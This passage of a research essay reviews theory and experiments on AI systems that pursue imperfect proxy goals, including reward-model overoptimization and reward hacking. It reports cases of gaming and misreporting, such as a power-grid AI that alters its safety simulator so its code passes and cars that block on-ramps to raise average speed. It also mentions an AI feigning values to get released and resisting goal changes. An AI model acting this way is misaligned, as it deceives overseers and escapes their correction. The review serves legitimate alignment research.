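Suppose beauty could fall below 0, so that the world became actively ugly. If its floor were −10, the AI would push beauty down to −10 and happiness up to 4.32, for a total of −5.7. If the floor were −100, the total would be about −96. Happiness could never rise above about 4.32, because at that level it would use up the whole budget. But the AI would keep lowering beauty, because each further drop would free a small amount of resources for happiness.

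Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which this can happen. For any level of value, however terrible, and any good that the proxy leaves out, the AI will eventually bring value down to that level or below if the good's floor is low enough. This holds whatever the proxy counts and whatever route the AI takes.

This is true exactly when the world meets a condition called compactness. For every level of value, the set of states that are at least that good and that the budget allows, ignoring the floors, must include its own edges and must not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a result that is either impossible or undesirable.

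Flo's summary of the theorem in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, lists some conditions that together are enough for the AI to leave people worse off than if they had never used it. The floors must be low enough, and each unit of a good must take at least some fixed amount of resources. The resources needed to increase one good, and the benefit of increasing it, must not depend on the levels of the others. Each further unit of a good must also add less value than the last, with the gain shrinking towards zero. Many goods seem to have such diminishing returns. For example, a tenth close friend probably adds less to a life than the first.

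Without diminishing returns, an omission can be harmless. In the case mentioned earlier, Neth's agent counts only one of two good things but still reaches the best possible state. A unit of either good takes the same resources, there are enough resources for 5 units in total, and the good the agent counts is worth twice as much as the other. The agent puts everything into the good it counts, for a total value of 10, and a perfectly informed agent would do the same. If the other good could fall to −10 units, the agent would produce 15 units of the one it counts, and the total value would rise to 20, because each unit of the other good it gave up would free resources for a unit worth twice as much.

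### Neth's two objections

Neth thinks compactness is in one way too weak a condition to explain when proxies fail. The original example meets it, but suppose the world starts with 2 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, well within the budget. If value is the sum of the two, it starts at 4 and ends at 4.25, so the AI leaves people slightly better off. This happens because beauty cannot fall below 0. If it could fall to −0.3, value would end at 3.96 and people would be slightly worse off.

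The second theorem therefore concerns what would happen if floors were low, and real floors probably vary a great deal. An AI that left out friendship could at worst leave people with no friends. Freedom from suffering might have a very low floor, because it is hard to see any limit to how much suffering a large universe could contain. An AI that left out freedom from suffering could do far more damage, even if people initially cared equally about both.

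Neth's other objection is that compactness is too strong, because it excludes any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. If no state can be worth less than 0, then every state that the budget allows is worth at least 0, including states in which beauty falls without end. The set of states stretches to infinity, and the condition fails. Yet an incomplete proxy can still do harm on such a view. Neth converts the total of happiness and beauty into a score between 0 and 1:

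*V* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*x* + *y*)))

If the world starts with 3 units of each good, its score is 0.998, and the best feasible score is 0.999. The AI lowers the score, as it did when the goods simply added up, but only to 0.986. As with the bounded views in the last section, an AI can eliminate one of the two things people care about and still preserve nearly all the value.

### A well-rounded world

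Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. Minimal Balance requires that in every best feasible state, at least one uncounted good is above its floor. Under the first theorem, all the uncounted goods end up at their floors, so if Minimal Balance is true, the AI can't reach a best feasible state. To use this condition, people only have to agree about which states are best, without putting numbers on anything.

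To support Minimal Balance, Neth imagines that each good has a representative in a negotiation over the budget. A reasonable deal would give something to at least one of the goods that the proxy ignores. This is plausible if the proxy omits goods because they are hard to measure, since such goods can still matter a lot.

A world can fall short of the best and still improve on ours, so Neth adds a stronger condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some good that the AI's goal leaves out is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that good at its floor is worse than today's world. If the condition holds, the AI will eventually make things worse than they are now. The condition assumes that people can rank states against today's world, but not that they can say how much better one state is than another.

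Neth gives the example of an academic department that counts only its publications. The department might do well to publish more papers that are each slightly less significant, but if every paper were trivial, no number of them would make up for the loss.

In the example with happiness and beauty, a world without beauty is worth at most 4.25 if the goods add up. Actual Balance is then true if the world starts with 3 units of each good, which are worth 6 in total, but false if it starts with 2 units of each, which are worth 4. If the goods multiply, Actual Balance is true in both cases, because a world without beauty is worth nothing.

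Actual Balance is close to the conclusion Neth wants to prove. The exchange argument proves that the AI will strip the world of whatever its goal leaves out, and Actual Balance is the further ethical claim that such a world would be worse than ours. This claim is more modest than Yudkowsky's claim that some omissions would leave a future worth almost nothing, and many more people could accept it.

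The condition is also less certain to hold if the AI has far more resources than people do today. Suppose the budget in the example rises from 20 to 1,000,000. An AI that counts only happiness then reaches 19.9 units of it. If the values of the goods are added, that is more than three times the value of a world with 3 units of each, though only 53 per cent of the best feasible value, 37.9. People who lost all beauty might still be much better off than they are now. If the values are multiplied instead, the result is still worth nothing.

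### Two ways to measure the loss

Neth defines two measures of what an incomplete proxy costs. Ideal proxy loss is the value of the best feasible state minus the value of the state the AI produces. Actual proxy loss is the value of today's world minus the value of the state the AI produces, so it is negative if the AI improves things. With the original budget of 20, the losses are:

| | Goods add up | Goods multiply |
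|---|---|---|
| **Ideal proxy loss** | 2.40 | 11.0 |
| **Actual proxy loss, starting with 3 of each** | 1.75 | 9 |
| **Actual proxy loss, starting with 2 of each** | −0.25 | 4 |

Ideal loss is also the most that would be worth giving up to find out what people really value and pursue that instead. If total value is the sum of the goods, giving up anything less than 2.40 units is worthwhile. Value fragility is a claim about ideal loss, because Forethought's scale compares each future with the best feasible one. Someone choosing between switching on this AI and leaving the world as it is needs to know the actual loss, and the two measures can support different conclusions.

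### Goods that the AI has no reason to remove

The exchange argument assumes that lowering an uncounted good always frees resources, but it may not when that good is a by-product of something the goal does count. If a beekeeper cares only about honey, the bees still pollinate the neighbours' orchards, and trying to stop them would reduce the honey. Similarly, an AI that valued only scientific discovery might keep scientists healthy and free to argue if that led to more discoveries.

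Economists studied the same problem long before AI researchers did. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this fear is justified if effort on the tested skills makes it harder to work on the others. If teaching the tested skills makes the others easier to teach, the case for paying by test scores is stronger.

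By-products, like the workers in the paperclip example, are safe only until the AI finds a more efficient way to achieve its goal. The better an AI is at finding such alternatives, the fewer by-products people can rely on.

Other goods, such as people's freedom to name their own children, use hardly any energy or matter, so an AI that didn't value them would gain almost nothing by abolishing them. But it would also have no reason to protect them, and might remove them while doing something else.

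An agent may also care a little about things that nobody rewards it for. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a builder whose client can measure whether the work is on time but not how carefully it is done, even though a careless job is worthless to the client. They show that the client should pay a fixed wage, because any bonus for punctuality would draw all the builder's attention away from care. This works only if the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus and to divide the time as the client asks.

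*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this economic theory to AI systems. It models an AI whose behaviour depends partly on its developers' evaluation and partly on what they really want. Suppose a task has two equally important qualities, developers measure only one, and the value of each is the square root of the effort that goes into it. Splitting effort evenly would then produce the most value. If the AI's behaviour depends equally on the evaluation and on the true goal, it puts 20 per cent of its effort into the unmeasured quality and achieves 95 per cent of the maximum value. If the evaluation has 90 per cent of the influence, those figures fall to 1 per cent and 77 per cent.

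In this example, the unmeasured quality always gets something because the first bit of effort spent on it is extremely productive. Wang and Huang note that an AI may abandon a quality completely when that first bit of effort is less productive. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that gave up customer satisfaction even though it gave satisfaction some weight, so giving every good some weight is not a complete safeguard.

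Wang and Huang also argue that evaluations will cover a shrinking share of what matters as AI systems use more tools, because tools can interact. If each tool and each pair of tools needs its own check, an AI with 10 tools needs 55 checks, and one with 100 needs 5,050. Developers who can run ten checks per tool would cover everything in the smaller system but only about a fifth of the larger one. Their argument may be too pessimistic, since a single general check, such as whether the finished work does what the user asked, could catch problems with many pairs at once.

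### Changing the goal along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to make the AI keep every uncounted good at its present level. If the world starts with 3 units of happiness and 3 of beauty, an AI that must keep beauty at 3 can raise happiness to 3.58. The total is then 99 per cent of the best feasible value, compared with 64 per cent without this constraint. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend that firms do something similar by giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a bonus for output takes no attention away from quality. But an AI that acts on the whole world would have to preserve a huge number of things that nobody had listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept is difficult.

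Their other remedy is to update the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, people look at the state of the world and either give the AI a new proxy or turn it off. The new proxy should count the goods with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that add the most value per extra unit of resources.

Suppose an AI pursues only happiness, and the world has 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty. If total value is the sum of the two, a little extra spending on beauty adds four times as much value as the same spending on happiness, so people tell the AI to pursue beauty instead. As it moves resources from happiness to beauty, the total rises from 6 to a peak of 6.64, when the two goods are equal. People must stop the AI at that point. If they react too late, it will continue until there are 4.25 units of beauty and no happiness.

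Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating the AI's goal can guarantee steady improvement if the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the AI can be wasteful, it might destroy a vast amount of something its goal leaves out for a tiny gain, and the safest choice would be to turn it off immediately. They also show that people can combine the two remedies to reach the best feasible state, by repeatedly telling the AI to move resources from the least sensitive good to the most sensitive one while it holds everything else still.

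Neth doubts that people could follow this procedure. They would have to measure every good, since any of them might need to enter the proxy at some point, and know how much each one adds to true value. But people use proxies because they can't measure these things. The proof that the combined remedy reaches the best state also relies on compactness, which Neth has already rejected as too strong. Using several proxies at once would help only if together they covered everything important.

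These doubts weaken the guarantee more than they weaken the case for changing a proxy in practice. People often know which of two things they need more of, even when they can't measure either. A parent who works too much, for example, knows that another hour at home would be worth more than another hour's pay. Neth agrees that changing a proxy can sometimes prevent failure, and discusses a less demanding policy of stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse.

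More seriously, people may not notice a problem in time. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine an AI that runs the software for a power grid and tries to minimize outages while passing safety simulations. Most outages happen because the grid shuts down to protect itself, so the AI loosens the safety limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid's operators see fewer outages and perfect test results until a catastrophic blackout. They could easily have forbidden this trick if they had thought of it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

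Marklund and colleagues still think that an AI should do better if it keeps learning what people want than if it pursues a goal they fixed at the start. It could ask about outcomes it was unsure of, and people could correct it while it worked. The researchers leave open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. At a minimum, the AI would have to let people change its goal, and an AI intent on its current proxy would have a reason to resist that.

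Distance would eventually make it impractical to update even a cooperative AI's goal. A report from the Andromeda galaxy would take about 2.5 million years to reach Earth, and a corrected goal would take as long to travel back.

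## How close to human values is close enough?

If people can't correct an AI once it is running, its goal has to be close enough to human values from the start. Whether a goal is close enough depends on how we measure closeness. An AI that slightly misjudges every possible future is fairly safe, but one that judges almost every future exactly right may be disastrous.

### Small errors about everything

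Suppose people rate every possible state of the world from 0 to 1, and the AI's rating of each state differs from theirs by at most ε. The AI's favourite state is then at most 2ε worse than the best one. To prove this, call the humans' value function *u* and the AI's *v*, and let *B* be the humans' favourite state and *A* the AI's:

1. *u*(*A*) ≥ *v*(*A*) − ε, because the AI overrates *A* by at most ε.
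2. *v*(*A*) ≥ *v*(*B*), because *A* is the AI's favourite.
3. *v*(*B*) ≥ *u*(*B*) − ε, because the AI underrates *B* by at most ε.

Therefore *u*(*A*) ≥ *u*(*B*) − 2ε. If ε is 0.05 and the best state is worth 1, the state the AI rates highest is worth at least 0.9. In the worst case, the AI rates the best state at 0.95 and gives the same rating to a state worth 0.9. This bound holds however powerful the AI is and however many states it searches. A maximizing AI can lose half the value of the future only if it misjudges at least one state by 0.25 or more.

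Large errors are usually about unfamiliar situations. The story goes that British officials in colonial Delhi paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras to collect it. The number of dead cobras was a fair measure of what the officials wanted while people only caught wild ones, but it became useless once people started farming them.

The bound only has to hold for states that the AI can bring about. A system that recommends films can't do much, so a rough idea of what people like may be good enough. A more capable AI can bring about more states, many of them strange, and its value function has to be accurate about those too. More capable systems may also be better at learning what people value, but nobody knows whether they will learn it accurately enough to cover the additional states.

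On a fussy moral view, keeping an AI's error to 0.05 or less is harder than it sounds. Forethought's common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on a view that sets no upper limit on value. An AI that rated this utopia at 0.8, as someone with a bounded view might, would be wrong by almost 0.8, though most people would probably say the AI had excellent values.

Developers also can't check every state. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), a paper on comparing learned reward functions, points out that a good result on test data shows only that a function is accurate for similar data. An AI that optimizes the function may reach situations the test didn't cover.

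### One bad error among a million states

Cross and colleagues study how much researchers could rule out by checking that a trained agent's value function is close to the human one before letting the agent optimize the world. They call a value function catastrophic if, as an agent pursuing it grows ever more powerful, the expected human value falls to that of the worst state.

In the simplest version, the world has a finite number of states, and the test limits the share of states the agent may get wrong. Suppose there are a million states and people consider none of them perfect. An agent could rate 999,999 of them exactly as people do and still be catastrophic if it gave the worst one a perfect rating of 1. The railway agent that overrated a crash made this kind of error. Cross and colleagues prove that a test can exclude every catastrophic value function only if it allows no errors.

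An agent must make more mistakes to be catastrophic if people consider some states perfect. Suppose they rate 1,000 of the million states 1. If the agent also rates even one of these 1, it can't rate any other state higher, so it has no reason to prefer the worst state. A catastrophic agent must be wrong about all 1,000 perfect states and at least one more. The proof assumes that people use at least three different ratings. This is reassuring for anyone with an easygoing moral view, on which many futures are about as good as possible.

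An agent that isn't catastrophic in this sense can still do harm. If it rated all the perfect states correctly but also gave one terrible state a rating of 1, it would be indifferent between 1,001 states. If every state started out equally likely, it would end up in the terrible one about once in 1,001 times under the formula for optimizing power given earlier.

Cross and colleagues then consider a continuous world, in which a state might be the exact position of every atom in a box. People's ratings change smoothly from one state to the next. The researchers' test now allows small differences everywhere and large ones in a small share of states. However strict they make it, some catastrophic value function will pass. To construct one, we start with the human value function, lower its highest ratings slightly, and add a thin spike that rises to 1 at the worst state. We also need a dip to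 0 somewhere else, so that the ratings still cover the whole range. The resulting function will pass the test if the spike is thin enough.

The spike may not even need to be very thin. In a world with ten dimensions, a spike whose base is a tenth as wide as the world in every direction covers only one ten-billionth of the states. A million random checks would all miss it about 99.99 per cent of the time. Checking the worst state directly wouldn't help much, because the spike could be at a nearby state that is almost as bad.

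These theorems show that catastrophic value functions exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Similarly, no practical driving test could rule out a driver who handles every road in the country perfectly except for one bridge, where she steers into the river. Examiners don't worry about her because nobody learns to drive like that. However, she is dangerous only if her route happens to cross that bridge, while an AI that rated the river above every other destination would seek it out.

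Cross and colleagues say that the function in their proof is "not particularly natural". They expect the most natural value functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned with human values. To estimate the danger, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each value function. Machine-learning models tend to learn simple functions, which might make an isolated spike unlikely. But simplicity depends on the language we use to describe the functions, and we can choose a language that makes any particular function as probable or improbable as we like.

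### Every value, with the wrong weights

A tradeoff proxy counts every human value but weighs them wrongly. An agent with this proxy still moves toward the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which getting more of one good requires accepting less of another.

Cross and colleagues prove that if all we know about an AI is that it has every human value, we can guarantee only that the outcome will be no worse than the worst state on the frontier. If the range of feasible states is limited, some tradeoff proxy will bring human value down to a given level or lower exactly when at least one state on the frontier is worth that little to people. The proof shows that for any state on the frontier, however bad, we can construct a value function that always prefers more of each good and still ranks that state first.

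The restaurant example from earlier shows how much the owners' loss depends on the shape of the frontier. The owners value satisfaction, *a*, and meals, *b*, at 2*a* + *b*, while the agent values them at *a* + 2*b*. If neither can be negative and the budget is *a* + *b* ≤ 1, the agent puts everything into meals, which is worth 1 to the owners out of a possible 2. If the budget is instead *a*² + *b*² ≤ 1, the agent chooses about 0.45 units of satisfaction and 0.89 of meals, which is worth 1.79 to the owners out of a possible 2.24.

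The last column of the table shows what happens if the owners value the product of the two goods instead of the weighted sum:

| Budget | Agent's choice | Value kept if owners value 2*a* + *b* | Value kept if owners value *a* × *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***a* + *b* ≤ 1** | *a* = 0, *b* = 1 | 50% | 0% |
| ***a*² + *b*² ≤ 1** | *a* = 0.45, *b* = 0.89 | 80% | 80% |

With the straight budget, each extra meal reduces satisfaction by the same amount, so an agent that prefers meals even slightly will give up satisfaction completely. With the curved budget, each extra meal reduces satisfaction by more than the last, and the agent stops before satisfaction runs out. If the owners value the weighted sum, any tradeoff proxy would leave them with at least 50 per cent of the best feasible value on the straight budget and at least 45 per cent on the curved one.

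The agent in this example has badly wrong weights, because it treats satisfaction as half as important as meals when it is twice as important. Neth mentions a milder case, in which people don't know the right weights and just add the goods up. An agent that maximized *a* + *b* on the curved budget would keep 95 per cent of the value.

If value is a weighted sum of goods that can't fall below zero, we can calculate how accurate the AI's weights need to be. If each weight is within 10 per cent of the correct one, the AI's score for any state is also within 10 per cent of that state's true value. By the same reasoning as in the 2ε proof, the AI then achieves at least 0.9/1.1, or about 82 per cent, of the best feasible value, regardless of the budget or the number of goods. If the weights are within 1 per cent, it achieves at least 98 per cent. Leaving out a good altogether is an error of 100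 per cent in its weight, and with an error that large the guaranteed share is zero.

Giving each value nearly the right weight also doesn't guarantee a good future if bad things can cancel out good ones. Suppose the value of a future is its happiness minus its suffering, and an AI gives suffering 10 per cent too little weight. It has to choose between a future with 10 units of happiness and no suffering and one with 101 units of each. People would rate the first at 10 and the second at 0. The AI rates the first at 10 and the second at 101 − 0.9 × 101 = 10.1, so it chooses the second. The small error in the weight produces a large error in the rating because it is multiplied by 101 units of suffering. Nearly correct weights may therefore be enough for an AI that trades friendship against art, but not for one that trades happiness against suffering on a huge scale.

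### Faces without noses

The size of an AI's errors depends partly on how it acquires its values. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the argument that AI threatens human existence, Grace (2022) suggests that Yudkowsky's examples are weak evidence of what happens if an AI gets every value slightly wrong, because they remove one value completely.

Grace compares human values to human faces. Faces could be called fragile, because a face without a nose looks nothing like a normal one. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but systems that learn from photographs of faces almost never do. Similarly, someone who tried to list all human values from memory might forget boredom. In 2009, writing such a list may have seemed close to how people would give an AI its values, but modern systems learn from huge numbers of examples.

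Grace also finds it hard to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. She doubts that an AI would ruin the future because it had a slightly different concept of justice, or cared a little too much about satisfaction relative to joy. She accepts that an AI can't learn anyone's values exactly from a limited number of examples, though more data should reduce the error. She sees how close the AI's values need to be as a question of degree that nobody has answered.

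One reply is that a face generator only produces typical faces, which is much easier than finding the most face-like image possible. When researchers search for the image that an object-recognition network responds to most strongly, they often get noise and strange repeating patterns that no person would recognize. An AI that searched for the future with the highest score on its learned value function would be doing something similar. Like the spike in Cross and colleagues' proof, these images get a very high score from the network and mean nothing to people, so spikes of some kind do occur in real networks, even if the one in the proof is artificial.

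This reply is a serious problem for the comparison with faces, but it doesn't settle how bad an AI's favourite future would be. Ordinary photographs give limited information about the world, and a network that could also touch things, move around them and see what happened next might learn concepts closer to ours and have fewer spikes. The image that most strongly triggered a person's sense of a face might look grotesque too. An AI could also use what it had learned without searching for the highest score.

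Another reply is that an AI can understand human values without sharing them. A con artist may know what a lonely widower hopes for and use that knowledge to empty his bank account. If a network can learn what faces look like, it can probably learn what people value, but its developers still have to make it act on that knowledge. Grace acknowledges a version of this problem, which is that an AI could have almost any goal if it only pretended to have the values its developers wanted so that they would release it. More examples of human values might only make it better at pretending.

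### What counts as a small difference?

Grace and her critics also need a way to measure how far apart two sets of values are. Counting changed letters in a recipe is a poor way to measure how much the cake will change, because turning "tsp" into "tbsp" triples the salt, while rewording the whole recipe can leave the cake the same. Yudkowsky measures distance in bytes when he claims that changing a few bytes in a 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness would ruin the result. He may be right, but a system that learns from examples may make errors of a very different kind.

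How close an AI's values are to ours depends partly on whether we measure distance in the AI's terms or our own. Two ideas of a good life that seem almost identical to people might be far apart in the AI's representation of the world, and the reverse could also be true. Some researchers therefore think it makes little sense to ask whether human values are fragile without specifying which changes to them we mean.

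Skalse and colleagues show that an obvious measure, the straight-line distance between two value functions, doesn't work either. This distance is calculated by squaring the differences between the two functions' ratings of each outcome, adding them up and taking the square root. If one agent rates three outcomes at 0.01, 0 and −0.01, and another rates them at −0.01, 0 and 0.01, the distance is only about 0.03, yet the agents want opposite things. If one agent's ratings are 1, 0 and −1 and another's are 100, 0 and −100, the distance is about 140, but they agree about every choice.

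The 2ε bound has the same limitation. In the first of these cases, no rating is off by more than 0.02, but the best and worst outcomes also differ by only 0.02, so an agent could still end up with the worst one. The bound is useful only if ε is small compared with the difference between the best and worst outcomes.

Skalse and colleagues propose a better family of measures. Before comparing two reward functions, they remove any differences that can't affect which course of action an agent prefers, such as overall scale. In the simple example, we can divide each list by its length, meaning its distance from a list of zeros. The agents that agree about everything are then at distance 0, and the ones that want opposite things are at distance 2, the maximum.

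The paper proves that if a distance of this kind is small, an agent that optimizes one function instead of the other can lose only a little, even in the worst case, and that if the distance is large, the worst-case loss is large too. Any other measure with both properties must agree with this one up to constant factors.

There is a good way to measure how close two value functions are, at least in a world with a finite number of states and actions. But the result depends on how actions change the world, so two functions that are close in one environment may be far apart in another. An AI that invented new technology would change what actions could do, so it could change this distance. People would also need the true value function to measure the AI's distance from it, and nobody has written one down for human values as a whole.

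### Pointing at what people want

Developers might give an AI the goal of doing what people want, instead of a list of everything people value. In the same way, a person in a restaurant can order whatever her friend is having without knowing what the dish is. This might reduce errors about unfamiliar states as well as omissions, because the AI could work out what people would think of a situation that nobody had foreseen.

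Yudkowsky and Soares think it is possible in principle to build an AI that aims at what people want. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that this limits how hard the problem is. Such an AI could follow people's values as those changed. Developers wouldn't have to settle all of moral philosophy first, or identify every human desire, give each the right weight and fix the result forever, a task Yudkowsky and Soares think would be hopeless.

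But this removes only the difficulty of specifying so many values. Developers would still have to make the AI care about the right thing, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the instruction contains concepts that are hard to get right. One is "humanity", which might or might not include people who will live in a thousand years, or a computer copy of someone's brain. Another is what people are "trying to do". A smoker who buys a packet every morning but wishes she could stop is trying both to smoke and to quit. An AI that went by her behaviour would bring her cigarettes, while one that went by what she would want if she were wiser might hide them.

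If an AI's values are defined by a pointer such as "what people want", a single mistake in interpreting it could affect every value at once, whereas a mistake in a list of values may leave many items correct. An AI that took "what people want" to mean whatever they click on would misunderstand friendship, freedom and art in the same way.

In very unfamiliar situations, there may not be a right answer for the AI to find. People today have no settled opinion about how many copies of one mind there should be, and they might reach different conclusions depending on who explained the question and in what order. The 2ε bound assumes that every state has a true value. If some of the states a powerful AI could create have no true value under human values, we can't say how far off the AI's ratings of them are.

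Yudkowsky and Soares think it matters much more that an AI lets people change it when they realize they have made a mistake, even if the change would completely alter what it does. Developers who could count on that could start with a rough pointer and improve it. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect that keeping an AI willing to accept such changes will get harder as it becomes more capable.

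## What happens when trained AI systems pursue partly right goals?

The theorems show that an AI with a slightly wrong goal could do very well or very badly, but not which is more likely. Experiments on trained systems give some evidence on this. Researchers pick a true goal, train an AI on an imperfect version of it, and measure how well the AI achieves the true goal as it pursues the imperfect one harder.

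### A score that rises and then falls

Developers often train chatbots with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for what people want, and a chatbot can pursue it too far. Measuring this with real people is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with another AI model, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these judgements to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

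They then pursued each proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. Either way, the gold score rose at first and later fell. Two formulas fitted the results well:

Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

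Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *R* is the improvement in the gold score, and *d* measures how far the answers have moved from those the original model would give (it is the square root of a standard measure called KL divergence). *α* and *β* are fitted to the data. Roughly, *α* sets how fast the score rises at first, and *β* sets how soon the proxy's errors offset that rise.

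Suppose *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.2. With best-of-*n* sampling, the improvement peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers, and disappears when *d* is 5, which means choosing from about 200 billion. If *β* is half as large, the peak is twice as high and occurs at twice the value of *d*. Larger proxies had smaller values of *β*, so a language model could pursue them further before its answers got worse.

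These curves fall gradually after their peaks. With reinforcement learning, the improvement disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, whatever *α* and *β* are. But if either formula held indefinitely, the score would eventually fall without limit. Gao and colleagues also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and found that their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who expects a more capable system to exploit a proxy sooner, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

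A gold score of zero is the original model's average, so a chatbot that falls back to zero has lost its gains from training but is no worse than the original. Nothing on this scale corresponds to extinction or to the best feasible future. The gold model may also share some of the proxies' mistakes, because the researchers built both similarly. Human judges can also miss what they care about. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. An experiment that treats its judge as infallible can't detect such errors.

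The same pattern appears in newer training methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much it helps to collect more comparisons. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score attainable with each proxy rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to this quantity, 500 times as much data increases it by only 40 per cent, and doubling the gain achieved with 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons. More data brings a proxy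 closer to the true goal, as Grace expected, but the benefit grows very slowly.

### When a small change in the goal makes a big difference

A true score doesn't always fall when an AI pursues a proxy hard. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran experiments in small simulated worlds, such as grids with a few dozen squares. They made each proxy by mixing the true goal with an unrelated random one. The true score rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 results. Random mixtures may not resemble the mistakes that real developers make, so the figure is weak evidence of how often real proxies fail.

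Karwowski and colleagues' explanation is more useful because it shows how a gradual change in an AI's goal can produce a sudden change in the result. Suppose a walker wants to get as far north as possible, but her faulty compass leads her somewhat east of north. In an open field, every step still takes her farther north. Then she reaches a long, straight fence that runs one metre south for every two metres east.

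If the walker's compass is wrong by 20 degrees, she turns left at the fence because that takes her further in the direction she thinks is north, and it also takes her further toward true north. If it is wrong by 30 degrees, she turns right for the same reason, but this takes her south. The switch happens at about 27 degrees. Two walkers whose compasses are wrong by 26 and 28 degrees have almost the same goal and follow almost the same path across the field, but they end up at opposite ends of the fence.

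The simulated worlds limit what an agent can do. A test run only within those limits would have shown no important difference between an agent with the right goals and one with partly right goals.

### Rare but enormous errors

Carlsmith's sketch of value fragility works only if the link between two value functions disappears at the extreme, rather than just weakening. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model an option's proxy score as its true value plus an error, and show that whether the link disappears can depend on how common very large errors are. The errors can have light tails, as height does, or heavy tails, as wealth does, which make very large errors more common.

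Suppose the options' true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An AI picks an option at random from those with a proxy score above some threshold. In the light-tailed case, the errors follow the same bell curve. In the heavy-tailed case, the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*³. The table shows the average true value of the AI's choice:

| Proxy score required | Light-tailed errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
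|---|---|---|
| **Above 10** | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| **Above 100** | 50 | 0.03 |

When the errors in a score have light tails, about half of a high score comes from true value, so a stricter threshold leads to better choices. When the errors have heavy tails, nearly every very high score comes from a huge error, so a stricter threshold leads to choices that are hardly better than average.

Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic, but how bad it is depends on what an average option is worth. A chatbot's average option is an ordinary answer, so the effort is wasted. But if an AI could arrange the matter of a galaxy in any way, the average arrangement would be worth nothing to anyone, and the result would be the nearly worthless future that Yudkowsky fears.

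The researchers then looked for heavy tails in two real reward models. They gave one 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. The evidence was less clear when they gave it random strings. They also searched for text with extreme scores, but the highest score they found was only about 2.2, compared with about 0.3 for the chatbot's usual output. This suggests that the errors were light-tailed too.

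That finding is encouraging, but it covers only two fairly small reward models. The favourable result for light tails also requires the errors to be independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. If an AI can raise its score by taking resources from something people value, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, even light-tailed errors could do serious harm. Future systems might also learn from rewards such as profit, which can have much heavier tails than a chatbot's ratings.

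### Proxies that worked until an AI pursued them

Developers usually choose a proxy because it is correlated with what they want in ordinary circumstances. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a score that is correlated with the true score while an AI follows some ordinary pattern of behaviour. Reward hacking occurs, under the paper's definition, when an AI that pursues the proxy gets a lower true score than the ordinary behaviour did.

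One of their simulations has a few self-driving cars among human drivers on a motorway. The true goal is to keep everyone's total travel time short, and the proxy is average speed. Among human drivers, higher average speeds go with shorter travel times. But the trained cars learned to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway moved quickly while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely.

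The table gives the true scores in five such tests. Higher scores are better, including when they are negative, and they are comparable only within a row. The "restrained" column gives the best result for an AI that pursued the proxy but also had to stay close to ordinary behaviour:

| Test and flaw in the proxy | Ordinary behaviour | Proxy, unrestrained | Proxy, restrained | Trained on the true goal |
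|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Traffic:** counts speed, not travel time | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| **Pandemic policy:** leaves out political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| **Insulin doses:** puts money before health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| **Chatbot:** uses a weaker reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| **Watering tomatoes:** rewards a robot for standing where all the plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

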